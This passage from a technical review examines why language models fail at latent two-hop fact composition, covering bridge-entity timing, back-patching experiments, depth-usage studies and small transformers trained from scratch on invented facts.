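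The results also varied sharply by category. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, swaps between animals rarely succeeded, and swaps between number words never did. The spider example is therefore weak evidence of how often swaps between animals work. Countries were also the bridge entities that models handled best in SOCRATES, which seems to favour the fact-dependent reading. But Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the space that the lens vectors describe, or it may represent them within that space but in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. Either way, a model could compose facts through a number and still fail the swap test. The same caution applies to questions that Khandelwal and Pavlick's model answered correctly without any readable intermediate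 step, because a swap requires an intermediate representation to replace.

Each lens vector stands for a single token, so names that span several tokens are a further problem. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built vectors for whole words. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word and stop just before it, averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages, and contrasted the result with the averages for other words. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, using these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping only the first tokens of the two names did not. On a larger set of two-hop prompts, ordinary lens swaps succeeded significantly less often for longer names, while the new vectors worked about equally well at every length. Some of the failures attributed to models in such tests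 are therefore due to the limits of the lens.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, whose parameters are not public. However, the researchers released their code and prompts, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters.

The swaps are strong evidence against the no-composition reading on the prompts where they succeed. They don't distinguish between the other two readings, because Sonnet 4.5 already answers nearly all of the 50 prompts correctly. To learn why a model fails, researchers have to intervene on questions it gets wrong, for example by moving the bridge entity to an earlier layer.

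## Failures where the bridge entity arrives too late

For each of six models, Biran and colleagues collected hundreds of two-hop questions that the model got wrong even though it could recall both facts, and compared them with questions it got right. They conclude that the bridge entity sometimes forms in such a late layer that the remaining layers can't retrieve the second fact.

### Matching failures with successes

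Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop prompts with well-documented Wikidata entities as the bridge entities. To exclude shortcuts, they removed any prompt that a model answered correctly without the named entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). These filters removed 10–14% of the prompts, depending on the model. They did not search training text for co-occurrences, a check later used to build SOCRATES, so some memorised links may remain.

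A question counted as a failure only if the model completed both single-fact prompts correctly but got the two-hop prompt wrong. For a success, the model had to get the two-hop prompt and the first fact right. Biran and colleagues did not check the second fact for successes, so some may come from shortcuts. They sampled up to 100 successes and 50 failures for each type of bridge entity, which gave 172 to 656 successes and 202 to 595 failures per model.

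### When the bridge entity forms

The researchers used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the last token of the first-hop phrase ("Imagine" in the example). They copied the hidden state after each layer, inserted it at each layer of the describing run, and generated three descriptions each time. If any description named John Lennon, they counted him as decodable from the copied state. They searched for the answer the same way at the last token of the prompt.

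In the table, the first number in each pair is for successes and the second for failures. The layer is the average first layer from which the bridge entity could be decoded.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity decodable | First layer | Answer decodable at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 73% / 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 71% / 33% |
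| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 74% / 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 86% / 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 80% / 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 77% / 52% |

Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity in 41–78% of failures, not far below the rate for successes. In Llama 3 8B the two rates were equal. So a model that fails to name Yoko Ono has often still retrieved John Lennon, unless Patchscopes itself produced his name from the song's title.

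In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average in failures than in successes. The delay was three layers in Llama 3 8B but only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures. This is modest support for the late-arrival explanation, and Biran and colleagues give no margins of error for the averages.

Even the clear delay in Llama 3 8B might not cause the failures. The successes and failures are different questions, and a model may have learned some entities less well than others. If it learned little about a singer, it may need more layers to retrieve the singer's name from a song title, and its stored link between the singer and their spouse may also be weaker. The bridge entity would then form late in many failures, even if forming earlier would not have helped.

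The successes do show the expected order. In Llama 3 8B, on average, the bridge entity appeared at "Imagine" around layer 9 and the answer appeared at the final token between layers 13 and 14. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found a similar order with the logit lens, with unstated intermediate results tending to appear in the middle layers, before the final answer. Interventions suggested that these results helped to produce the answer. Liu and colleagues found that the order can reverse on longer chains.

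The last column shows that in 33–65% of failures, the right answer was decodable at the final token even though the model did not output it, which is unexpected under the late-arrival explanation. Some of these matches may be due to chance, because Patchscopes made about 100 attempts at each layer of a 32-layer model. But if many are genuine, the second hop often produced the right answer, and the model failed only in selecting it over other answers.

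### When information moves on too early

For the second hop, the final token needs information from "Imagine". Biran and colleagues used attention knockout to find the layers in which it arrives. When position $i$ gathers information, attention gives each available position $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Setting the attention score between two positions in a layer to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so no information passes directly between them in that layer. The researchers blocked the final token from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time. If the model then stopped giving the right answer, they concluded that those layers carry information the model needs.

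They also looked for two other signs that information had reached the final token. One was that Patchscopes could decode the bridge entity there. The other was that the bridge entity was the most probable word in the output of an attention or MLP sublayer at that token. At least one of the three signs appeared in 71–97% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly.

In five of the six models, all but Llama 2 13B, the first sign of transfer came about two to nine layers earlier in failures than in successes. The pattern is clearest in Llama 3 8B. In its successes, the bridge entity formed at layer 8.9 on average, and the first sign of transfer came at layer 10.2. In its failures, the first sign of transfer came at layer 7.5, but the bridge entity did not form until layer 11.9. The final token may therefore have taken information from "Imagine" before Lennon was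 represented there. The order also reversed in failures in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B, but in the other three models the bridge entity formed before the first sign of transfer even in failures.

However, when the model had answered correctly, Biran and colleagues counted a knockout only if it made the model lose the right answer. When the model had answered incorrectly, they counted any change in the generated text. This looser criterion is easier to meet in early layers, so information could seem to move earlier in failures even if it doesn't. The published averages also pool all three signs, so they don't show how much the knockout contributes. A changed output doesn't show what information the model was passing on, which could be Lennon or just the title of the song.

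### Sending a hidden state back to earlier layers

If Lennon forms too late for the layers that hold facts about him, returning him to those layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call back-patching:

1. Run the model on the two-hop prompt. Save the hidden state at one position, either "Imagine" or the final "is", after a source layer such as layer 15.
2. Run the same prompt again. At an earlier target layer, such as layer 8, replace the hidden state at the same position with the saved one.
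3. Let the model continue from there and generate its answer.
4. Repeat with other pairs of source and target layers. Count the question as repaired if any pair gives the right answer.

In this example, the saved hidden state passes through layers 9 to 15 a second time. The researchers don't need to know the bridge entity, and they add nothing to the prompt or the model's parameters.

| Model | Failures repaired at the end of the first-hop phrase | Failures repaired at the final token |
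|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of failures. It also kept all the earlier successes correct, but only in the sense that at least one pair of layers left each right answer unchanged.

In Llama 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" worked best when the saved state came from the lower layers, where the first hop takes place. Patches at the final token worked best when they moved a state from upper layers into lower ones. Biran and colleagues suggest that these patches give the model more time for the second hop and access to facts that may be stored only in its lower layers.

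Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier patched hidden states to help Vicuna 13B answer two-hop questions. Of 1,104 questions, they kept the 46 for which the model could produce both facts. Patches into layers 6 to 16 worked best, whichever layer the hidden state came from. Patches into later layers worked badly, and the researchers suggest that by then the model had already processed the second relation and copied the result to the final position. This fits the idea that the bridge entity must be available early for the second hop, although 46 questions from eight combinations of relations is a small sample.

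### How many repairs are luck

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of a source layer and an earlier target layer. Every patch disturbs the computation, and a disturbed model may happen to produce the right answer. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each patch has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of the 496 succeeds is then

$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%$$

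This is close to the repair rates for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The real chance of a lucky repair is hard to estimate because neighbouring pairs of layers tend to produce similar outputs, so they are not independent attempts. If luck explained every repair, models with more layers should have higher repair rates, but Llama 2 13B, with 780 pairs, has a lower rate than Llama 2 7B. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all the repairs, but it could still explain a large share of them.

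Researchers could measure that share with a control, such as copying in the hidden state from an unrelated prompt, trying all the same pairs of layers, and counting how often the right answer appears. Biran and colleagues report no such control.

Serval (2026) ran a similar control on a different task in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* The small model SmolLM3-3B had to work out a day of the week. It was right 96% of the time when it had to shift the day once and 36% of the time when it had to shift it twice, compared with 14% for guessing. Serval tried patching with 78 pairs of layers on the two-shift questions, then retested the two best pairs. In the control, the patched hidden state came from a prompt with a different answer.

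| Test | Layer 16 into layer 13 | Layer 19 into layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions | +7.7 points | +1.4 points |
| Second run, 420 questions | +2.8 points | +8.8 points |
| Third run, original 210 questions | +7.6 points | +1.4 points |
| Third run, 420 new questions | +8.6 points | −1.0 points |

The figures measure how much more accurate the model was with its own hidden state than with the other prompt's. In each run, a pair of layers beat the control, but the pair was different in the second run. Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably indicate where the second hop takes place. The advantage over the control is also much smaller than the repair rates Biran and colleagues report. The two measures aren't directly comparable, though, because Serval tested one pair at a time and included questions the model already answered correctly. Weekday arithmetic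 also doesn't require the model to recall a fact about a named entity.

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) copied hidden states from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B for every question, rather than picking the best pair of layers for each one. A trained classifier decided which token positions to patch. On 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% for chain of thought. The classifier chose almost every position except the start marker and a few tokens such as full stops, so in effect the model ran almost the whole question through layers 9 to 15 twice.

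This gain is easier to interpret than a count in which any pair may succeed, but it is small, at about 6% of the questions the model originally got wrong. That figure understates how often the method helped the model combine facts it knew, because Jan and colleagues did not check whether the model knew the single facts. However, they appear to have trained the classifier on the same 1,024 questions, so the method might do worse on new ones.

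Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical method. It gives the right answer only for some pairs of layers, and a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which pairs those are. They expect chain of thought to work far better for getting correct answers.

Even a genuine repair has several possible explanations. The extra layers may complete a first hop that the original run left unfinished, as Biran and colleagues suggest for patches at "Imagine". They may let layers that store facts about Lennon process a hidden state that now represents him. Or they may strengthen a correct answer that was already present but too weak to become the output. Only the second explanation requires the bridge entity to have arrived too late. Liu and colleagues add that a back-patch may restore early recall of facts from later in the chain, which in their account can happen before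 the model resolves the bridge entity.

### Whether longer chains use more layers

If a model works through the hops of a question in successive layers and can run out of layers, it should use more of its depth on questions with more hops. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier part of the text and measured how much this changed the model's processing of later tokens. From the size of these changes, they calculated a depth score:

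$$d = \sum_{\ell} \ell \cdot \frac{e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m}$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by $e_\ell$, the effect of skipping layer $\ell$. If only layers 10, 20 and 30 matter, with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (30 + 40 + 30) / 6, or about 17. If a harder question reversed these effects to 1, 2 and 3, the score would rise to about 23.

Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 examples for each number. The score did not increase with the number of hops, or with difficulty on a set of mathematics problems. They conclude that the models don't break a problem into parts and build on the results in deeper layers.

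In the same study, Csordás and colleagues infer that the second half of the layers mostly refines the probabilities of possible next words, because skipping these layers affected the next word but had little effect on the processing of later tokens. They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Each layer of the larger model corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. A larger model may therefore spread the same steps over more layers instead of adding new ones, which could explain why scale made so little difference to latent composability in SOCRATES.

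These results give mixed support to the late-arrival explanation. If only the first half of the layers can build on earlier results, the bridge entity must form earlier than the total number of layers suggests. In the failures of Llama 3 8B, it formed at layer 11.9 on average, only about four layers before the middle of the model. But the results also count against the idea that models normally complete one hop and then start the next in deeper layers.

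However, the depth score could miss a second hop because it includes only effects on later token positions. If late layers retrieve Yoko Ono at the final "is", the score leaves out their most important effect, which is on the next word. The paper also uses randomly chosen examples and does not mention checking whether the models answered them correctly. If a model is guessing on four-hop questions, there is no reason to expect it to use more layers for them.

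Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) reached a partly different conclusion in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* They gave models short family stories with 2 to 10 hops, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model had to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with the word "daughter".

The researchers used the logit lens to find the layer at which the right relation became readable at the final token. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at about the same layer for all story lengths. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

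Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in the story, for example from "brother" to "father", and restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time. If restoring it at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer, the information has already moved to other positions. This happened in earlier layers when the stories were longer, so the models seem to spread a longer chain over more layers partly by starting sooner. The original information also began to reach the final token earlier in longer stories, but this pattern did not hold for stories with more varied relations.

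| | Csordás and colleagues | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | The model's parameters (MQuAKE) | The prompt |
| Length of chain | Up to 4 hops | 2 to 10 hops |
| Answer | Often several tokens | One token |
| Main measure | Effect of skipped layers on later tokens | Layer at which the answer is readable, and movement of information between tokens |
| Examples per length | 20 | 100 for the logit lens, up to 30 for patching |
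| Result | No extra depth for longer chains | Some extra depth, clearest in larger models |

Curth and colleagues use the more sensitive measure for this purpose, because they examine the position that produces the answer. But in their task the model never has to recall a fact about an entity it has just derived, since it can combine "son" and "sister" from general knowledge of families. A model could combine relations this way over many layers and still fail to retrieve Lennon's spouse at layer 20, if it stores that fact only in earlier layers.

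Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories in two ways. When they updated all the parameters, the models used much more of their depth, and harder stories took more layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. The researchers suggest that the models had already used all their layers and had none left for extra hops. When they made only small updates to the attention sublayers, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but the right relation became readable no earlier for short stories than for long ones. The need to predict ordinary text may therefore limit how many layers a pretrained model can use for composition.

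### Three causes of failure

A model that knows both facts may still fail because the bridge entity never forms, forms too late, or forms in time but isn't used in the second hop. The decoding results allow a rough estimate of how often the first happens, if we assume that the bridge entity forms in every success and that Patchscopes misses it equally often in successes and failures. In Llama 2 7B, Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity in 56% of successes and 41% of failures, so it would have formed in 41/56, or 73%, of failures and never formed in the other 27%. The same calculation gives 16% for Pythia 12B, 10% for Llama 3 70B and almost nothing for the remaining three models. These estimates are too low if the models used shortcuts in some successes and never formed the bridge entity.

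The first cause probably matters more for some kinds of questions. Biran and colleagues chose bridge entities with many recorded facts, which models should retrieve easily. Bridge entities that are years may be harder to retrieve, since they were decodable less often than countries in SOCRATES questions.

The delays in four models, the signs of early transfer in five, and the repairs by back-patching each have another possible explanation, but together they make late arrival a plausible cause of some failures, especially in Llama 3 8B and 70B. It is a weaker explanation for Llama 2 13B, where the bridge entity came no later in failures, information did not move earlier, and back-patching repaired the fewest questions.

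The results for Llama 2 13B instead suggest the third cause. The bridge entity was decodable almost equally often in the model's successes and failures, and at almost the same layer, but the answer was decodable in 71% of successes and only 33% of failures. The difference therefore seems to arise after the first hop. Zhang and colleagues likewise read Biran and colleagues' study as evidence that higher layers often don't use a bridge entity that the model has retrieved.

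Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found one way this can happen. They reused Biran and colleagues' data but changed the wording to prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold and the bridge entity is Maria. In 568 questions where every entity was a person, they compared how highly Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer, the bridge entity and the spouse of the first person (Mozart's wife, Constanze). The right answer ranked highest of the three in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4% and the first person's spouse in 5.3%. When the right answer did not rank highest, the bridge entity did about nine times out of ten, which is the same mistake that Yavuz's small models typically made.

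Yu and colleagues then traced which layers and positions contributed to the output. In the failures, the upper layers drew more heavily on the word "mother", where the model had already worked out "Maria". This information reached the final position around layer 28 (the last is layer 31). The remaining layers did carry out the second hop, making "Leopold" more likely, but they made "Maria" even more likely.

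Liu and colleagues also found weak second hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on multi-hop questions that the models failed despite knowing each individual fact. Entities later in the chain were harder to decode than when the models succeeded, especially in the early layers at the final token. Even in the deepest layers, the answer was often no more prominent than the bridge entities. The researchers attribute these failures partly to poor recall in the context of the longer question and partly to attention that doesn't extract the answer strongly enough.

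Late arrival and failed use are hard to separate in Yu and colleagues' example, because the model might have answered "Leopold" instead of "Maria" if the information about Maria had reached the final position sooner. They describe their results as only partly in line with Biran and colleagues' account. To address the problem, they added and trained a mechanism that lets lower layers attend to the higher-layer hidden states of other positions, which improved four language models on five reasoning datasets. This shows that access to higher-layer states can help, but the models also received new parameters and training, so the improvement does not measure how many of the original failures came from late arrival.

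A more direct test would use several questions whose answer is Yoko Ono, each describing John Lennon differently, with some descriptions that the model resolves in early layers and others that it resolves later. If timing is the cause, the model should fail more often on the descriptions it resolves later, and copying its representation of Lennon into an earlier layer should correct those failures more often than a control patch does.

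## Models trained from scratch on invented facts

A language model may fail a two-hop question about John Lennon's spouse because the bridge entity forms too late, or because it learned the fact about his spouse in a way that doesn't support a second hop. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how the model learned each fact, which is very hard to establish for a model trained on web text. Several groups have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, choosing which facts the model sees in combination and which it sees only alone.

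### Single facts and withheld combinations

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that many later studies reuse. Its generated data has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. Each entity and relation is one token. With names in place of the numbered tokens, a single fact looks like "Mira, mother, Tolva" and a two-hop question looks like "Mira, mother, employer". The model has to supply the next entity.

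The model is trained on all 40,000 single facts. The isolated facts, 5% of the total, appear only on their own. The other 95%, the combined facts, also appear in two-hop examples, each of which chains two combined facts. (Most papers call the combined facts in-distribution and the isolated facts out-of-distribution.) The researchers leave many possible chains out of the training data and use them as test questions.

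Because the facts are random, guessing a popular answer does not help, and the model cannot have memorised the answer to a chain it never saw. This rules out the memorised links that may affect results on Compositional Celebrities.

### Composition long after memorisation

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer similar to GPT-2. After about 14,000 steps, it got over 99% of its training examples right but had never answered more than 9.2% of the withheld chains of combined facts correctly. With further training, accuracy on these chains rose to nearly 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit its training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On chains of isolated facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

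The speed of grokking depended on the number of two-hop training examples per combined fact. With 7.2 examples per fact, the model generalized only after the long delay. With 18, it reached 96.7% accuracy on withheld chains before it finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities while keeping this ratio fixed made no difference. Larger models learned in fewer steps but still failed on isolated facts.

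Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, the 38,000 combined facts give 273,600 two-hop examples. Memorising all of these and the 40,000 single facts means storing about 314,000 items, whereas composing takes fewer than 80,000, because the model needs only the single facts and a second copy of those it uses for second hops. The model memorises first because memorising is quick to learn. Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, then slowly favours the more compact solution. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, as expected if this explanation is right.

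### The two-hop circuit

Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with patching to see how the trained model composes facts. For "Mira, mother, employer", the layers up to layer 5 retrieve Tolva at the position of "mother" and mostly carry the relation forward at the position of "employer". The layers above layer 5 then combine Tolva with "employer" and retrieve the answer. Biran and colleagues proposed the same split between earlier and later layers for the question about *Imagine*.

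Tolva was already readable at layer 5 when the model had just fitted its training data. But replacing the hidden state that contained Tolva hardly affected the answer at that stage, and the effect grew only as accuracy on withheld chains improved. The model therefore represented the bridge entity for a long stretch of training while still answering mostly from memory. In later replications, the bridge entity was less clear at the earliest stage, but the second hop again developed late.

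The circuit also explains why the model fails on isolated facts. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the bridge entity forms at layer 5 for these questions too. But the second hop requires a separate copy of the second fact in the upper layers, and nothing in training requires those layers to store a fact that is never used as a second hop.

Results from a task that doesn't require chaining facts support this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and on comparisons between pairs of entities. The model learned to compare entities even when it had seen the relevant attributes only as isolated facts. It retrieved both values in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar contrast in Greenblatt's tests, where it could usually add two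 recalled numbers but could rarely name the element whose atomic number was their sum.

### One bridge entity, four questions

When a model fails on a chain of two isolated facts, either fact could be responsible. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues used four sets of test questions, a division they took from earlier work by Ye and colleagues. Zhang's group matched Wang and colleagues in model size and in the numbers of entities, relations and facts, and used 7.2 two-hop examples per combined fact.

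Suppose that the model learns four facts about Tolva:

- Mira's mother is Tolva (combined).
- Oren's teacher is Tolva (isolated).
- Tolva's employer is Brask (combined).
- Tolva's birthplace is Quell (isolated).

These facts form four two-hop questions, none of which appears in training.

| Question | First fact | Second fact | Right answer | Accuracy on questions of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
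| Who employs Mira's mother? | combined | combined | Brask | about 100% |
| Who employs Oren's teacher? | isolated | combined | Brask | over 80%, but later in training |
| Where was Mira's mother born? | combined | isolated | Quell | near zero |
| Where was Oren's teacher born? | isolated | isolated | Quell | near zero |

The model can say who employs Oren's teacher, Tolva, although it has never seen the fact about Oren in any chain. It only needs to have seen "Tolva's employer is Brask" as the second fact in other chains, such as a question about the employer of Sela's friend, who is also Tolva. But it cannot say where Mira's mother was born, even though it knows that her mother is Tolva and where Tolva was born.

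When the bridge entity forms can't explain this difference, because "Who employs Mira's mother?" and "Where was Mira's mother born?" have the same first hop. The model represents Tolva at the same position and in the same layer for both questions, which differ only in the second hop.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

Zhang and colleagues first asked why an isolated fact works as a first hop. They took the question about the employer of Mira's mother and replaced the hidden state for Tolva at layer 5 with the one the model forms for "Oren, teacher". If the model represents Tolva the same way in both cases, it should still answer "Brask". They also replaced the hidden state at "employer" with one from a question that has a different answer, so that the model could not use an answer already present there.

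Early in training, most of these replacements failed, so the model's representation of Tolva depended on which fact had led to her. Replacements from other combined facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer questions like the first in the table. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later, along with questions like the second. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, which confirms that the model relies on this hidden state. The growing similarity between representations is a plausible explanation for the model's success on these questions, although the matching timing doesn't prove that one caused the other. Once "Mira's mother" and "Oren's teacher" lead to nearly the same vector, the upper layers can process both in the same way.

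The next test concerned the second hop. When the model completes the single fact "Tolva, birthplace", the lower layers have already found Quell by layer 5. Zhang and colleagues asked how much work remains for the upper layers. They looked for a single matrix $W$ that predicts the final hidden state from an earlier one for every fact:

$$h^{L} \approx W h^{\ell}$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ and $h^{L}$ are the hidden states at the relation's position after layer $\ell$ and after the last layer. The prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect for single facts, even those not used to fit the matrix, but much worse for two-hop questions. The upper layers therefore seem to do little with a single fact except convert an answer already there into the form needed for output. In a two-hop question, they have to bring in Tolva from another position and look up a fact about her.

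Blocking attention led to the same conclusion. Accuracy on single facts fell sharply when the researchers blocked the relation from attending to the entity in the lower layers, but hardly changed when they did so in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, blocking the second relation from attending to the bridge entity's position had almost no effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8.

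Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers learn from single facts to output an answer but not to derive it. These layers have often received Quell and output the word "Quell", but they have never had to produce Quell from Tolva and "birthplace".

To test this conclusion, the researchers gave the upper layers the training they had lacked. After normal training, they alternated more of it with rounds that trained only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts. In those rounds, they fed in hidden states for "Tolva" and "birthplace" instead of the tokens. The model was given no new two-hop examples, yet its accuracy on both failing types of question rose substantially. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because removing the suspected cause largely removed the failure.

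The result doesn't show whether the upper layers "lack the fact", as Wang and colleagues put it, or "lack the ability to reason with it", as Zhang and colleagues do. The same layers can look up Tolva's employer, so whatever they lack concerns particular facts. This small model can compose some facts but not others because of which layers store them.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, fixed the failure by changing only the training data. They repeated each individual fact with a placeholder token, which moved the fact's relation to the position that the second relation occupies in a two-hop question. An ordinary 8-layer model trained on 200 entities then learned to chain isolated facts, and generalised completely after a long delay.

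This worked only under certain conditions. The model failed when just the isolated facts appeared in the new format. When some of the isolated facts did, it succeeded partially in the small data set and failed in one of the original size. It also failed without any two-hop examples. Venuto and Venuto hypothesize that the combined facts connect the new format to the two-hop examples, so that the model treats every fact in that format alike. The result itself shows that a standard transformer can learn to compose a fact it has never seen in a chain.

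### A direct link from subject to answer

Withholding a chain from training rules out a memorised answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model takes two steps. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on single facts with no two-hop examples, and the models failed on every chain. They then added a trivial type of training example, the identity bridge, in which the model has to repeat a bridge entity. The models trained with these examples answered nearly all two-hop questions in the simplest data set, where each subject belongs to only one chain.

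They studied this effect in a model so simple that it cannot work in steps. Each token $x_t$ adds a fixed list of scores, one for every possible output, and the output with the highest total wins:

$$\text{scores} = \left(\sum_t E_{x_t}\right) W_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $E_{x_t}$ is the token's embedding and $W_{\text{proj}}$ turns the sum of the embeddings into scores. With invented numbers, the question about the employer of Mira's mother might look like this:

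| Token | Tolva | Brask | Another bridge entity | Another employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| mother | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| employer | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

The relation "employer" raises every employer's score equally. Brask scores highest only because Mira's list gives it 2 points. Those points link Mira directly to Brask, and the model never looks up Tolva's employer.

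No training example connects Mira with Brask, but the identity bridge leads the model to link them. Tolva's list must give high scores to Tolva, because of the identity bridge, and to Brask, because of the fact about her employer. Mira's list must give a high score to Tolva. Training by gradient descent tends towards simple solutions in which such lists share a structure, so Mira's list comes to resemble Tolva's and gives Brask a high score too. Lin and colleagues proved that, for a large enough version of this simplest data set, the right answer always scores highest with the identity bridge and never does without it.

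The direct link works less well when subjects belong to more chains. If Mira has a mother and a teacher with different employers, her list has to favour both employers. Accuracy fell steadily in both the simple model and standard GPT-2 as the number of chains per subject rose from one to nine. It also fell in models in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Lin and colleagues take the shared decline as a sign that real transformers use the same direct link, but this evidence is indirect, since harder data could also make two-step reasoning fail more often. When the researchers strengthened weight decay or started training from smaller random parameters, GPT-2 did better on the harder data, and its hidden states for "Mira, mother" moved closer to those for "Tolva".

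They also looked for the link in pretrained models, which they fine-tuned on single facts from TwoHopFact. For a question about the birthplace of a novel's author, they used a prompt that leaves out the author, such as "the novel was born in the city of". Fine-tuning made the correct city much more likely after this prompt when the model answered the two-hop question correctly, but only slightly more likely when it answered wrongly. However, novels don't have birthplaces, so the model may well process the prompt as a question about the author and reach the city through the author. We would expect this pattern from a direct link, but composition could produce it too.

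The identity bridge probably doesn't explain the successes that Wang and Zhang report. In their models, changing the hidden state for Tolva changes the answer, and a direct link from Mira to Brask would not depend on that state. Venuto and Venuto also tried the identity bridge on their more complex data, without two-hop examples, and the model did not learn to answer any type of two-hop question.

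### The cost of each further hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training longer chains require. They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple English sentences, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", that linked 500 invented people through 20 relations. Every test question used a chain of facts that was withheld from training, although the model had seen the same facts in other combinations.

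| Hops | Training questions needed | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

These are the smallest amounts tested that brought accuracy above 80%, though the researchers did not try fewer than 20,000 questions for two hops. With each added hop, the number of training questions grew tenfold and the number of possible questions grew twentyfold, so the model could learn from a smaller share of the possible questions. The growth comes mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000.

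When the model trained on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped much less. Yao and colleagues attribute the benefit to building the circuit step by step, so that lower layers already handle the early hops when training moves to harder questions.

Patching showed that the trained four-hop model works through its layers in order. The first bridge entity had most of its effect in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in higher layers. Yao and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the number of layers $L$ must grow with the number of hops $k$, if the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the named entity:

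$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $d$ is the width of the hidden state and $H$ is the number of attention heads. For a small GPT-2 with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem is no help in deciding whether 8 or 32 layers are enough for two hops. The evidence that longer chains need more layers in practice comes from the experiments.

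### Exposure during pretraining

The experiments with numbered tokens do not show whether ordinary sentences would help a model to compose facts. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each a birthday, a university, an employer and other attributes, plus a friend and an enemy. They split the people into two groups, and each person's friend and enemy came from the same group as that person. For one group, pretraining also included two-hop statements, such as one giving the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of this exposed group and tested it on everyone else.

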